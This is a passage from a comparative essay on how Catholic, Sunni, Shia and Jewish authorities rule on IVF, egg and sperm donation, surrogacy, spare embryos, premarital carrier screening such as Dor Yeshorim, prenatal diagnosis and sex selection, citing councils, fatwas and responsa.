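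The argument from equality does not depend on *Humanae Vitae*, so it can persuade people who accept contraception. Its weak point is the comparison with manufacture. In ordinary IVF the embryologist puts sperm and egg together, but the sperm enters the egg unaided and the embryo develops by itself. Parents who have endured years of treatment also seldom think of the child as a product. The doctrinal office would answer that it is describing the relationship between the technician and the embryo, whatever the parents feel. That relationship is clearest when a clinic grades embryos and discards the poorer ones.

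The line between assisting and replacing intercourse is also hard to draw. In gamete intrafallopian transfer, a doctor places eggs and sperm together in the woman's fallopian tube, so that conception happens inside her. Some Catholic moralists accept this if the couple collect the sperm during intercourse, using a perforated condom. Others reply that the procedure still replaces intercourse. The Vatican has not ruled on the technique by name.

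*Dignitas Personae* (2008), a second instruction, repeated the prohibition and applied it to newer methods. It rejected injecting a single sperm into an egg, freezing embryos, and freezing eggs for IVF. It accepted hormone treatment and surgery to unblock the fallopian tubes, because the couple then conceive by intercourse. It noted that even in the best clinics, more than 80 per cent of the embryos created are lost. Defenders of IVF answer that many naturally conceived embryos also die. Catholics reply that nobody created those embryos expecting most of them to die.

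The instruction offered no solution for embryos already frozen. Some Catholic theologians had proposed that married women adopt them. The doctrinal office praised the intention but thought the proposal raised the same problems as surrogacy, and it called the situation an injustice that nobody can put right. In 2024 its declaration *Dignitas Infinita* again condemned surrogacy as an offence against both the child and the woman who carries it.

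### Sunni Islam: seven methods and a withdrawn permission

Few Muslim jurists objected to separating conception from intercourse. One exception was Abd al-Halim Mahmud, who from 1973 to 1978 headed al-Azhar, a leading Sunni centre of learning in Cairo. According to Aoyagi's *Assisted Reproductive Technologies in Islam with Special Reference to Twelver Shia*, he rejected every kind of test-tube conception because the child would lack parents and human warmth, and because the world already had too many people.

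His view did not last. On 23 March 1980 Jad al-Haqq issued what Aoyagi describes as the first fatwa in the Muslim world on IVF. Later writers often call it the al-Azhar fatwa, but he issued it from Egypt's state fatwa office and became head of al-Azhar only in 1982. He allowed IVF if the sperm and egg came from a husband and wife and the laboratory did not mix them with anyone else's. He forbade donor sperm and donor eggs. He also rejected growing a couple's embryo in an animal for a time before returning it to the wife. According to Georgetown University's abstract of the fatwa, a child conceived by a forbidden method belongs to the mother's line only, like a child of adultery, and a doctor who takes part commits a sin.

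The reason for these limits is lineage. *Islamic Law, Assisted Reproductive Technologies, and Surrogacy* (Shabana, 2021) explains that Islamic law ties fatherhood to a lawful sexual relationship and motherhood to biology. A man can deny paternity by a formal oath, but nothing can dissolve the tie between mother and child. Classical jurists never had to decide whether motherhood came from the egg or from giving birth, because the woman who supplied the egg was always the one who gave birth. Some modern jurists say the mother is the woman who supplied the egg. Others say she is the woman who gave birth, citing the Quran's statement (58:2) that people's mothers are those who gave birth to them.

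The Muslim World League council in Mecca considered the subject at its seventh session, in 1984, using a study by one of its members, Mustafa al-Zarqa. The council counted seven methods and allowed three. Two of these involved only a husband and one wife. In the third, a couple's embryo was placed in the womb of the husband's other wife, who had volunteered to carry it because the first wife had lost her womb. The council allowed this in cases of necessity. The idea appealed to jurists because the husband was married to both women, so nobody could call the pregnancy adulterous. Its defenders also compared the second wife to a wet nurse, who feeds another woman's child from her own body.

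Some members of the Muslim World League council soon had doubts, which the council considered at its eighth session, from 19 to 28 January 1985. They worried that the second wife might have intercourse with the husband at about the time of the transfer and conceive a child of her own. She might then bear twins, and nobody would know which was hers. Or one embryo might die early in the pregnancy, leaving a single child whose mother could be either woman. The council asked the obstetricians present, who confirmed that this could happen, and it then withdrew the permission. IslamQA's *Is it permissible to put the sperm of the husband*, a fatwa on a popular Salafi website, quotes both rulings.

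The medical point was sound but narrow. The husband and the second wife could have avoided the risk by abstaining from sex for a few weeks, which the quoted text does not mention, and a genetic test can now identify each child's mother. If the council had worried only about twins, it could have added a condition, or could now restore the permission. But Shabana summarises the objections more broadly, saying that critics feared confusion over who the real mother was. That difficulty remains even with one baby and a perfect test, because jurists must still decide whether the mother is the woman who provided the egg or the woman who carried the child.

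The IslamOnline version of the council's Arabic text still shows signs of the change, because it refers to five methods of fertilisation outside the body but describes only four. It also shows how reluctantly the council allowed IVF. The council held that a woman may not normally uncover herself before a stranger, so a Muslim woman should treat her if possible, then a non-Muslim woman, then a trustworthy Muslim man, and finally a non-Muslim man. Her husband or another woman must be present. Because a laboratory could confuse samples, the council advised devout couples to use IVF only in extreme necessity.

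The International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah moved more slowly. In December 1985, its resolution *Test-Tube Babies (In-Vitro Fertilization)* (1985) postponed a decision and commissioned the Academy's president, Bakr Abu Zayd, to study the legal and medical aspects and send members his findings three months before the next session. In October 1986, at the session in Amman that also accepted brain death, the Academy adopted *Test-Tube Babies (In Vitro Fertilization)* (1986). This resolution also lists seven methods, but its list differs slightly from the earlier one.

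| Method | Muslim World League council, 1984 | Muslim World League council, 1985 | International Islamic Fiqh Academy, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband's sperm placed in his wife | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Couple's embryo placed in the wife | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Donor sperm placed directly in the wife | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not listed |
| Donor sperm and wife's egg joined in a laboratory | Not listed | Not listed | Forbidden |
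| Donor egg and husband's sperm, carried by the wife | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Donor egg and donor sperm, carried by the wife | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Couple's embryo carried by an unrelated volunteer | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Couple's embryo carried by the husband's other wife | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The gaps in the table make no practical difference, because each council's reasoning covers the methods it left out. The Academy gave general reasons, naming the confusion of parentage and the loss of motherhood. It allowed the two remaining methods in cases of necessity and with all precautions. Shabana reports that later Sunni fatwas have mostly confirmed the 1985 position. Serour, Aboulghar and Mansour (1996) note in one line of *Ethical Guidelines for Human Reproduction Research in the Muslim World* that surrogacy was once allowed and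 is now forbidden.

Sunni bodies agreed much less about spare embryos. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Excess Fertilized Eggs* (1990) tells doctors to fertilise only as many eggs as they need for one attempt. If any embryos are left over, doctors must leave them without care until they die, and nobody may put them in another woman. The Academy based the first rule on the "scientifically established" possibility of storing unfertilised eggs. This was optimistic in 1990, when very few babies had been born from frozen eggs. A woman who followed the rule would probably have had to repeat the hormone treatment and egg collection for every attempt.

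In December 1991 a conference in Cairo of about 200 physicians, religious scholars, lawyers and others took a more practical view. Serour and colleagues report that it let couples freeze spare embryos and use them later only while they were still married, which excluded widows and divorced women. It also allowed some research on frozen embryos with the couple's consent. Serour and his co-authors worked at a Cairo IVF clinic, where the stricter rule would have been inconvenient, but the Cairo position kept the councils' most important principle, that embryos must stay within the marriage.

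### Shia Islam: what counts as adultery

Most Shia jurists, like the Sunni councils, forbid donor sperm. They cite a saying of the sixth Imam, Jafar al-Sadiq, against placing semen where divine law allows only the husband's. The Iranian ayatollah Fazel Lankarani allowed insemination and IVF only between husband and wife, according to the online encyclopaedia Feqhemoaser's summary of his book. He relied on a verse of the Quran (23:7) that condemns those who seek anything beyond their lawful spouses.

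Ali Khamenei's 1999 fatwa rested on a different definition of adultery. Aoyagi explains that Khamenei took adultery to require physical intercourse, so insemination by syringe or fertilisation in a dish did not count. Asked about a woman whose husband was sterile, he answered that inseminating her with another man's sperm was permissible in itself, provided that the people involved avoided forbidden looking and touching. The same reasoning allowed a man to fertilise a donor's egg and have his wife carry the embryo. The Office of the Supreme Leader's *Some questions answered by His Eminence Grand Ayatollah Khamenei (d.)* extends it to surrogacy, and states that a child born from a couple's embryo is theirs even if another woman carried it.

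Khamenei permitted donor sperm but kept the classical rules of lineage, so the child is legally the child of the donor and the mother and has no claim to inherit from the man who raises it. He also had no objection in principle to sperm from an unknown man, which leaves the child's legal father unidentified. Iran International's *Egg And Sperm Donation Requires Fatwa, Deems Minister* quotes the head of an Iranian midwives' association, who said in 2023 that the few scholars who accept sperm donation require a known donor so that the child can inherit.

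Other senior jurists treated donor eggs and donor sperm differently. Ali al-Sistani, the leading Shia authority in Iraq, allows a man to fertilise a donor's egg in a laboratory and have his wife carry the embryo, but tells women to avoid the sperm of anyone except their husbands. Muhammad Husayn Fadlallah of Lebanon took a similar position. Sistani's office also notes, in its published answers on *Artificial Insemination*, that treatment may involve masturbation and the exposure of private parts. It accepts these only if the couple would otherwise face a hardship that people do not normally bear.

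Some jurists who consider donation adulterous solve the problem with temporary marriage, a fixed-term contract that Shia law recognises and Sunni law does not. A man may have more than one wife, so he can marry the egg donor for a day without touching her, and the embryo then comes from a married couple. Donor sperm is more difficult because a woman cannot have two husbands. She would have to divorce, marry the donor, and then remarry her first husband. Khamenei and Fadlallah thought a temporary marriage unnecessary. This matters because women often ask a sister for eggs, and a man may not be married to two sisters at once. *Shiite Perspectives on Kinship and New Reproductive Technologies* (Clarke, 2006) cites doctors who said that donation between sisters was relatively common in Lebanon.

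Aoyagi suggests that Khamenei may have wanted to raise Iran's birth rate, but admits that the evidence is thin. The dates count against this, because in 1999 Iran was still running the family planning programme it had begun ten years earlier to reduce births, and Khamenei published his call for a larger population only in 2014. His definition of adultery is enough to explain the ruling.

In 2000 Iran's parliament presented its own bill on embryo donation rather than simply adopting the fatwa. According to a 2023 SSRC essay, the bill's supporters spoke of the suffering of infertile couples and of the foreign currency such couples were spending on treatment abroad. The bill became law in 2003 after the Guardian Council, which checks legislation against Islamic law, approved it. Detailed regulations followed in 2005. A married couple may donate an embryo to another married couple, and the recipients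 must apply to a court. *An Evaluation of Iranian Judges' Decisions about The Act of Embryo Donation* (Milanifar, Behjati Ardekani and Akhondi, 2015) examined 80 court decisions from 2006 to 2011 and found that judges investigated and decided these requests in different ways.

The law expressly allows embryo donation, although the child is related to neither of the parents raising it, and leaves out egg donation, which would at least relate the child to the father. The legislators focused on the union of sperm and egg, which in a donated embryo took place within a marriage. *Debate in embryo donation* (2009) reports confusion over whether the embryos should be frozen ones left over from infertile couples' treatment or ones that clinics make from sperm and eggs donated by fertile married couples.

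Accounts also differ on donor sperm and eggs. Aoyagi says that the law forbids sperm donation and allows egg donation with a temporary marriage. The midwives' leader quoted by Iran International said that no law deals with sperm donation, so it is neither legal nor illegal. Her account fits the act better, since the act covers only embryos. *Challenges of Egg, Sperm, and Embryo Donation* (2025) records Iranian experts' complaints about other omissions, including whether Shia and Sunni Muslims, or Muslims and Christians, may donate to one another.

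An airstrike killed Khamenei on 28 February 2026 (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*). Many Shia jurists let believers keep following a scholar after his death but do not let new followers choose him. His existing followers can therefore still rely on the fatwa, while younger couples will need a living jurist who agrees with it.

### Judaism: supervised laboratories and two possible mothers

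Rabbis had discussed conception without intercourse for centuries. The Talmud considers the case of a virgin who becomes pregnant from bathwater in which a man has left semen. Peretz of Corbeil, a thirteenth-century French authority, warned a woman not to lie on sheets that another man had used, in case she conceived and her child later married a half-sibling. He did not suggest that such a child would be a *mamzer*, the offspring of adultery or incest, whom Jewish law bars from marrying most other Jews. Many later rabbis inferred that without intercourse there was no adultery, which is close to Khamenei's reasoning.

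In 1959 Moshe Feinstein relied on Peretz when he ruled that a wife who conceives with donor sperm has not committed adultery and that her child is not a mamzer. He would allow donor insemination in cases of great distress, with the husband's consent. He preferred a non-Jewish donor because Jewish law would not recognise the donor as the child's father, so the child could not unknowingly marry a sibling. Yoel Teitelbaum, the leader of the Satmar Hasidim, was outraged and held that the mixing of seed is adultery even without intercourse. Feinstein defended his reasoning but later stressed that he did not recommend the practice, partly because it could damage a marriage.

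When IVF arrived, the Jerusalem rabbi Eliezer Waldenberg opposed it even for a married couple. He thought a child conceived in a dish had no father or mother in Jewish law, so the husband did not fulfil the commandment to have children and therefore had no justification for producing sperm outside intercourse. Rabbis Avigdor Nebenzahl and Ovadia Yosef permitted it for couples who could not conceive otherwise. Most rabbinic authorities came to agree, reasoning that a man who produces sperm to have a child is not wasting it. Many still prefer that the couple collect the sperm during intercourse with a special condom.

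Rabbis have been much less concerned about spare embryos than the Catholic Church has. The Talmud describes an embryo in its first forty days as mere water, and many poskim (rabbis who rule on Jewish law) add that an embryo outside the womb cannot grow into a child without further help. They therefore allow couples to let unwanted embryos die, and some allow research on them.

They worried more about laboratory mistakes, because a mix-up could give a woman another man's child without anyone knowing. In Israel, the Puah Institute, which Rabbi Menachem Burstein founded in 1990 to advise infertile couples, began sending supervisors into clinics. These supervisors, usually religious women, watch the embryologist handle the sperm, eggs and embryos, check the names on each dish and tube, and may seal the containers between stages. The anthropologist Susan Martha Kahn, who studied Israeli clinics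 for *Reproducing Jews* (2000), describes them working beside the laboratory staff. Some rabbis require a supervisor, while others consider one only a welcome precaution, because Jewish law normally trusts professionals who would lose their livelihood if they were careless. The Muslim World League council feared the same mistake, but advised couples to avoid IVF where they could.

The rabbis found the question of motherhood harder. In the 1980s Zalman Nechemia Goldberg, a judge on the rabbinical court in Jerusalem, and several others concluded that the woman who gives birth is the legal mother. Their main proof is the Talmud's discussion of a woman who converts to Judaism while pregnant with twins. A convert counts as a newborn child without relatives, which should end any tie the twins had formed at conception. Yet the Talmud treats them as brothers through their mother, so birth must have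 created the tie. An ancient tradition also holds that God exchanged the unborn Joseph and Dinah between the wombs of Rachel and Leah, yet the Bible calls Joseph the son of Rachel, who bore him.

Neither proof is conclusive. The twins' case shows that birth is enough to make a woman the mother when conversion has cancelled the earlier tie, but not whether it is enough when that tie remains. The story of Joseph and Dinah is a legend, and rabbis are reluctant to derive law from legends. In 1993 Ezra Bick, an Israeli rabbi, argued in the journal *Tradition* that the egg donor should be the mother, because a man becomes a father through his seed alone and a woman also contributes seed. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach thought that the sources did not settle the matter and that families should take account of both women.

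Opinion in Israel then moved towards treating the egg donor as the legal mother. By about 2010, rabbis who worked with infertile couples reported that Ovadia Yosef and Yosef Shalom Elyashiv, the most influential Haredi authority of the time, favoured this view. Much of the evidence for their views is second-hand, and other rabbinic authorities still hold that the birth mother is the legal mother. The shift led more rabbis to require conversion when the egg came from a non-Jew. Under the older view, the child of a Jewish birth mother was already Jewish. The Conservative movement's law committee approved a responsum in 1997 that kept the older rule, basing the child's status on the birth mother.

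### One couple, one donated egg

Suppose cancer treatment has destroyed a 34-year-old woman's ovaries, but her womb is healthy and her husband is fertile. Her younger, unmarried sister offers to donate eggs. All three traditions would probably allow the sister to give her a kidney.

The Church would not allow a Catholic couple to accept the sister's egg, because it would bring a third person into the marriage. *Donum Vitae* would forbid the treatment even if the wife had eggs of her own, because conception would happen in a dish. The sister's generosity does not change this, since the Church judges the act before the motive. The couple may adopt, or seek treatment that would let them conceive by intercourse, though probably none exists for this wife.

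A Sunni mufti who follows the councils would also refuse, but for a different reason. He accepts fertilisation outside the body, and would have allowed the wife to use her own eggs. Here, though, one woman would supply the egg and another would carry the child, which the 1986 resolution forbids. According to *Gender, Religion, and In Vitro Fertilization* (Inhorn, 2002), Egyptian couples in this position can remain childless, foster an orphan, stay together while the husband takes a second wife, or divorce. Inhorn found that more and more educated, wealthy men were choosing divorce. A second wife could not donate an egg for the first to carry, either, because the Muslim World League council withdrew its approval of that arrangement in 1985.

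For a Shia couple, the answer depends on which jurist they follow. Fazel Lankarani would forbid the treatment. Khamenei would allow it without a temporary marriage, but the child would legally be the husband's and the sister's. According to *What is the Islamic view on commercial surrogacy through artificial insemination?*, a page on the Shia website Al-Islam, Khamenei held that the child inherits from the egg donor and that the wife resembles an adoptive mother. Sistani would also allow it, but he does not settle which woman is the mother and advises families to respect the rights of both. A jurist who insists on a temporary marriage could accept a donor from outside the family but would have to refuse the sister, because the husband cannot marry her while married to his wife.

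An Orthodox Jewish couple would take the question to their own posek. Even if he permits egg donation, as many do, he may hesitate when the donor is the wife's sister, because Jewish law forbids the husband to have relations with her. Some rabbis would prefer a stranger, while others would reply that egg donation involves no sexual relations. The child would be Jewish whichever woman is the mother, but which one is the mother would affect whom the child could marry if the sister later married and had children. If the woman who gives birth is the mother, the sister's children would be the child's cousins, whom Jewish law allows it to marry. If the egg donor is the mother, they would be its half-siblings. A cautious posek would therefore forbid such a marriage and tell the parents to make sure the child knows who donated the egg.

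## Genetic testing: screening couples and selecting embryos

A genetic test can take place before a couple marries, during a pregnancy, or on an embryo in a laboratory. Religious authorities judge these uses differently because a bad result can lead a couple to break off the match in the first case, end the pregnancy in the second, or discard the embryo in the third.

Many severe hereditary diseases are recessive, so a child falls ill only if both parents pass on a faulty copy of the same gene. People with one faulty copy are healthy carriers, but each child of two carriers has a one in four chance of the disease. The best-known example among Jews is Tay-Sachs, which destroys a baby's nervous system and usually kills before the age of five. About one Ashkenazi Jew in 30 is a carrier, according to Yehuda Yifrach, an Israeli rabbi who surveyed the halakhic debate in 2014. Both partners should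 therefore be carriers in about one Ashkenazi couple in 900, and without testing about one baby in 3,600 born to such couples would have the disease.

### Before marriage: Feinstein and Dor Yeshorim

Gordon recounts in *An Overview of Halakhic Issues Pertaining to Jewish Genetic Disorders* that in 1973 the Association of Orthodox Jewish Scientists asked Moshe Feinstein how to screen people for Tay-Sachs. Feinstein began with a verse in Deuteronomy that tells Israel to be wholehearted with God, which Rashi took to mean that people should not pry into the future. Feinstein thought the verse could apply here, since very few children have the disease. But the test had become easy, so a person who refused it might be closing his eyes to what he could see, and the birth of a child with Tay-Sachs would cause the parents great distress. Feinstein therefore advised people to take the test before marrying,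 and he wanted newspapers to publicise it. Yifrach points out that he never called testing a duty.

Feinstein insisted on secrecy because many people would refuse to marry a carrier, even one whose children would be in no danger. He thought most men should not hear about the test before age 20, or women before 18, since people tend to treat small problems as large ones. He also warned against any pressure to have an abortion. English versions of his answer differ on group testing. In a translation by the physician Fred Rosner, which Gordon quotes, Feinstein opposes testing a whole yeshiva or school, but in Daat Torah's blog post *Medical screening* (2025), he recommends it. Rosner's version fits better with Feinstein's demand for privacy.

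Joseph Ekstein, a Hasidic rabbi in Brooklyn who lost four children to Tay-Sachs, built a screening programme around secrecy. He founded Dor Yeshorim ("upright generation") in 1983, according to Dor Yeshorim's *Our Mission*, although Yifrach gives the year as 1985. The programme works in four steps:

1. A young man or woman gives a blood sample, usually at about 18, and receives a personal number that takes the place of a name.
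2. A laboratory tests the sample for a fixed list of recessive diseases. Dor Yeshorim keeps the results and does not tell even the person who gave the blood.
3. When a matchmaker suggests a partner, often before the first date, the two sides exchange numbers and call a hotline.
4. Dor Yeshorim replies that the match is either compatible or incompatible. It gives the second answer only if both carry the same disease, and then it offers counselling. If one of them is a carrier, the answer is "compatible" and neither learns any more.

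Testing before engagement suited people who reject abortion. Feinstein's association stated in 1973 that screening married or firmly engaged couples was unwise, because carriers would have few options except abortion or a childless marriage. *Genetics and genomic medicine in Israel* (2014) gives the same reason for early testing in strictly Orthodox Ashkenazi communities, which do not accept prenatal diagnosis as a means of prevention. The Forward's *a young couple tests compatibility* adds that matchmaking makes early testing practical, because it can be done before a relationship begins and nobody has to break one off.

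The secrecy addressed the fear of stigma. The Talmud advises a man not to marry into a family with repeated cases of epilepsy or leprosy, and Rashi extended this to any hereditary disease, so news that one person was a carrier could hurt their siblings' marriage prospects. According to Janglo's *Prevention Before Cure*, Ekstein's relatives had suffered in this way. Israel's national programme, by contrast, usually tests the woman first and her partner only if necessary (Zlotogora 2019), so a carrier learns her status even when her children are not at risk.

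Some rabbis went further than Feinstein. Avraham Shapira, a former Ashkenazi chief rabbi of Israel, called testing a commandment and a great need, and Zalman Nechemia Goldberg called it an obligation. Yifrach takes both quotations from Dor Yeshorim's own brochure, which may have left out any reservations the rabbis had.

Menashe Klein, a Haredi authority on Jewish law, forbade genetic testing before marriage. He argued from the Talmud that God assigns each man his wife, and that vetting the match shows a lack of faith. He also objected that couples do not test for infertility, which he thought a hundred times more likely than having a disabled child, and that screening prevents marriages that would have produced healthy children. Yifrach replies that Klein relied mostly on the Talmud's legends rather than its legal discussions, and that Maimonides rejected the idea that God compels anyone's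 choice of spouse. Klein's position is rare among such authorities, but 12.9 per cent of the religious Zionists in Yifrach's survey opposed testing for much the same reason.

The programme now reaches a large population. These are its own figures, from Dor Yeshorim (2025) and the January to March and April to June reports for 2026:

| Period | People tested | Couples checked | "Incompatible" results | Share of checks |
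|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44,567 | 54,765 | 756 | 1.4% |
| January–March 2026 | 10,127 | 15,404 | 220 | 1.4% |
| April–June 2026 | 13,403 | 15,486 | 285 | 1.8% |

Tay-Sachs accounted for 72 of the 756 incompatible results in 2025. That is about one in 760 checks, close to the one in 900 that the carrier rate predicts. Screening has not made the gene rare, because carriers still marry non-carriers and pass it on, so the disease would return if couples stopped checking. Dor Yeshorim says the 756 results saved families from disease, but this overstates the effect, since many of the couples called before they had met and might never have married.

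Before screening began in the 1970s, doctors in the United States and Canada diagnosed up to 60 new cases of Tay-Sachs a year among Jews, according to Chana's *Carrier screening*. YU News' *Science and the Ethics of Genetic Screening* (2004) reported that American births with the disease had fallen from about 50 a year to five. Dor Yeshorim claims to have eradicated Tay-Sachs from the Jewish community single-handedly, but *Do people from the Jewish community prefer ancestry-based or pan-ethnic expanded carrier screening?* attributes a 90 per cent fall to the carrier screening that began in the 1970s, about a decade before Dor Yeshorim. Dor Yeshorim's main contribution was probably to reach Haredi families who had stayed away from open screening.

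The secrecy also restricts what the programme can test for. A recessive disease threatens children only when both partners are carriers, so the organisation can protect them without identifying a single carrier. Fragile X syndrome, which causes intellectual disability, can pass from the mother alone, so an "incompatible" answer would identify her as the carrier. Yifrach reports that Dor Yeshorim did not test for it, and he advised couples to be tested at a hospital soon after the wedding. Huntington's disease, however, takes only one faulty copy of a gene. In a passage reproduced in Sefaria's *Beginning-of-Life in Halakha #1*, J. David Bleich holds that a person with the gene must tell a future spouse, and that silence might even make the marriage void.

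The same collection includes a protest by Sarah Dworcan, whose child was born with a rare disease after Dor Yeshorim had told her and her husband they were compatible. She complained that the standard test then covered only seven of 39 life-threatening Ashkenazi diseases and gave couples false security. The list has since grown, and in 2025 incompatible results on the standard panel involved 40 different conditions. Yifrach worried instead that Dor Yeshorim might break up matches over mild conditions such as hereditary deafness, which a cochlear implant can treat. In 2025 one form of hereditary deafness was the most common cause of an incompatible result, with 126 cases. Feinstein's reasoning was about a disease that kills small children, and it does not obviously extend to deafness.

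### May a state require the test?

In the Gulf, the main concern was inherited blood disorders such as sickle cell disease and thalassaemia, which are also recessive and are common where cousins marry. Muslim jurists generally accepted voluntary tests but disagreed about compulsory ones. At its seventeenth session, in 2003, the Muslim World League's council in Mecca encouraged testing but forbade governments to make it a condition of marriage, on the grounds that God had already set the conditions of the marriage contract. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah later ruled that governments could require testing. The jurist Amer Bahjat teaches the disagreement between the two councils with a line of verse.

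The International Islamic Fiqh Academy took 15 years to rule on genetics. In *Heredity, Genetic Engineering, and the Human Genome* (1998), it postponed a decision, a month after a joint symposium in Kuwait had supplied recommendations. In *Genetic Engineering and the Human Genome from an Islamic Perspective* (2012), it postponed the decision again and ordered a specialist seminar, which met in Jeddah in February 2013. That November it adopted Resolution 203, *Heredity, Genetic Engineering and Human Genome* (2013).

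This resolution allows premarital testing by safe and lawful means, and lets the authorities require it when the public interest justifies doing so. But it says that genetic counselling must not entail any mandatory action, so a couple who are made to take the test still decide whether to marry. The resolution also gives everyone the right to choose whether to learn a result, which would leave room for a programme like Dor Yeshorim's if the participants agreed to it.

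Saudi experience suggests that a test shortly before the wedding comes too late for many couples. The Saudi Ministry of Health (2007) reported about 4,440 incompatible cases in the Islamic years 1425 and 1426 (roughly 2004 and 2005). A symposium on the results proposed moving the test to secondary school, because by the time of marriage emotional and family ties made it impossible to cancel the wedding. Ekstein had dealt with this problem by testing people before they met. In the United Arab Emirates, a 2005 federal law makes screening compulsory, and the Abu Dhabi Department of Health's *Premarital Screening Standard* (2024) applies that law.

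The Catholic Church does not object to testing people before they marry, but it opposes any power to prevent the marriage. In *Casti Connubii* (1930), Pius XI condemned governments that barred people from marrying because they might have unhealthy children. In 1953 Pius XII told a congress of geneticists that doctors could, and often should, warn carriers of a serious hereditary disease about the burden ahead. He said doctors could advise against the marriage, but he distinguished this from forbidding it.

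### During pregnancy

Doctors can test cells from the placenta from about the eleventh week of pregnancy, or the fluid around the fetus (amniocentesis) from about the fifteenth. They cannot treat most hereditary diseases in the fetus, so the result mainly helps the parents decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Rulings on these tests therefore follow rulings on abortion.

Eliezer Waldenberg, who later opposed in vitro fertilisation even for married couples, was unusually lenient about abortion for Tay-Sachs. *Medical Halachic Aspects of Tay-Sachs Disease* (Maeir and Waldenberg, 1974) considered what a couple should do when amniocentesis revealed the disease, which was possible only after the first three months. Waldenberg allowed an abortion to spare the mother the anguish of bearing a child who was certain to die. According to Washofsky's *The fetus and fertility*, Feinstein attacked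 this ruling without naming him. Feinstein considered abortion murder and allowed it only when the mother's life was in danger, which Tay-Sachs does not cause. The two men agreed on the medicine, and Yifrach traces their disagreement to the status of the ban on abortion, which Waldenberg thought was rabbinic in origin and therefore easier to set aside.

Jaser and Ahaddour (2023) explain that most Muslim jurists have forbidden abortion after the fetus receives its soul, except for the mother's sake. Some jurists place that point 40 days after conception and others 120, and both groups rely on hadiths about the stages of growth in the womb. The Muslim World League council chose 120 days at its twelfth session. IslamOnline's *Aborting a foetus plagued with a fatal disease* quotes the council's decision, which forbids abortion for a malformation after that limit unless the pregnancy endangers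 the mother's life. Before 120 days, parents may request an abortion if a committee of trusted specialists confirms that the malformation is serious and untreatable.

The choice between a 40-day and a 120-day limit determines whether a couple can act on a test result. Doctors count a pregnancy from the last period, about two weeks before conception, so 120 days falls at about 19 weeks, which leaves time for either test and a decision. Forty days falls before eight weeks, earlier than doctors can take a sample. A couple who follow the 40-day limit can learn about the disease from these tests but cannot end the pregnancy because of it, unless the mother's own health is at risk.

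Resolution 203 of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy allows prenatal testing and abortion for a genetic disease, but sets no time limit for the abortion. It refers readers to the Academy's Resolution 56 "on Abortion", but that 1990 ruling is about using fetuses as a source of transplants. The Mecca council is a better source for a time limit. Resolution 203 also requires doctors to test newborns, because some diseases respond to early treatment.

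Catholic teaching allows prenatal diagnosis when it respects the life of the fetus and aims to protect or heal it. *Donum Vitae* (1987) forbids a woman to request the test with the intention of having an abortion if the result is bad. It also forbids doctors to encourage a link between testing and abortion, and condemns public programmes that create one. Amniocentesis can therefore be right for a woman who wants to prepare for the birth and wrong for one who has already decided to end an affected pregnancy. A doctor can rarely be sure what a patient intends, so the rule depends mainly on her conscience and the policies of Catholic hospitals.

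### Embryos in the laboratory

Embryo testing removes a few cells from an embryo about five days after fertilisation and examines their DNA, so that a clinic can transfer an embryo without the disease. Rabbis who forbid abortion can accept this, since many of them already let couples discard spare embryos. Rosner, whom Gordon cites, used the same reasoning to conclude that carriers may have their embryos tested and use only the healthy ones. Jewish Standard's *Playing catch-up with science* reports that many authorities agree, but that premarital screening is preferred because embryo testing requires expensive fertility treatment. Two carriers who are already married now have an option that did not exist when Feinstein's association advised against screening married couples.

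Resolution 203 permits embryo testing if the clinic takes care not to mix up samples. A mix-up could confuse lineage, which was also a concern in the earlier rulings on in vitro fertilisation. The resolution's English heading refers to diagnosis "before sperm culture", but the text describes tests after fertilisation. It does not address the Academy's 1990 instruction to fertilise only as many eggs as one attempt needs. When both parents carry a recessive disease, on average a quarter of their embryos will have it, so a clinic that tests needs several embryos to choose from. The Academy could reconcile the rulings by counting the eggs that testing requires as part of one attempt, but the resolution does not do so.

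The Catholic Church holds that embryo testing makes fertility treatment morally worse. The doctrinal office consulted the Pontifical Academy for Life and scientific experts on its instruction *Dignitas Personae*. The instruction rejects embryo testing, however severe the disease, because it depends on in vitro fertilisation and because its purpose is to select some embryos and destroy others. It treats that destruction as abortion.

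The Pontifical Academy for Life made a further argument at a congress on genetics and eugenics on 20 and 21 February 2009. AsiaNews (2009) reported that the academy's president, Rino Fisichella, presented the event as a response to the idea that some people are less valuable than others. In a lecture at the congress, *The Risks of Pushing Towards Perfection*, Chyrowicz (2009) used the term "selective eugenics" for attempts to prevent the birth of babies with serious defects. Benedict XVI warned in an address (Vatican, 2009) that eugenics could return without a state ideology, through a mentality that prizes efficiency, perfection and physical beauty.

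Parents who want to avoid Tay-Sachs would reject the comparison, since they are not trying to improve a population and nobody is forcing them. But people can share the concern about how society comes to see disabled people without accepting Catholic doctrine. Yifrach quotes the American bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind and supported a woman's right to abortion. She opposed testing fetuses in order to abort the disabled ones because she believed that life with a disability is worth living.

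### Choosing a child's sex

Embryo testing also reveals sex, so couples can use it to choose a son or a daughter. The Muslim World League council ruled on sex selection in November 2007. It told Muslims to accept the child God gives them, and recalled the Quran's criticism of pre-Islamic Arabs who were ashamed at the birth of a daughter. It allowed natural methods, such as diet and the timing of intercourse, but forbade medical intervention except to avoid a hereditary disease that affects one sex. A committee of at least three trustworthy doctors must approve each case. Under this ruling, a couple could test embryos to avoid having a son with haemophilia, but not because they have five daughters and want a son.

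Jewish law gives the second couple a better argument. Gordon notes that a man fulfils the commandment to have children only when he has both a son and a daughter, so a father of five girls has a religious reason to want a boy. *Developing Halakhic Attitudes to Sex Preselection* argues that rabbis should treat sex selection separately from the selection of other genetic traits. But the rabbi Avram Reisner, quoted in the Jewish Standard, ruled out testing embryos to choose a child's sex. The Catholic prohibition on selecting embryos also covers sex selection.

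### Altered genes and risk scores

Both Muslim councils distinguish treatment from enhancement. The Muslim World League council ruled on genetic engineering in 1998. According to Islamweb, it allowed genetic engineering to prevent or cure disease and forbade interfering with genes on the pretext of improving human offspring. The Jeddah council was postponing the subject at the time, but later took the same view in Resolution 203, which also forbade treating sperm and egg cells with the methods then available.

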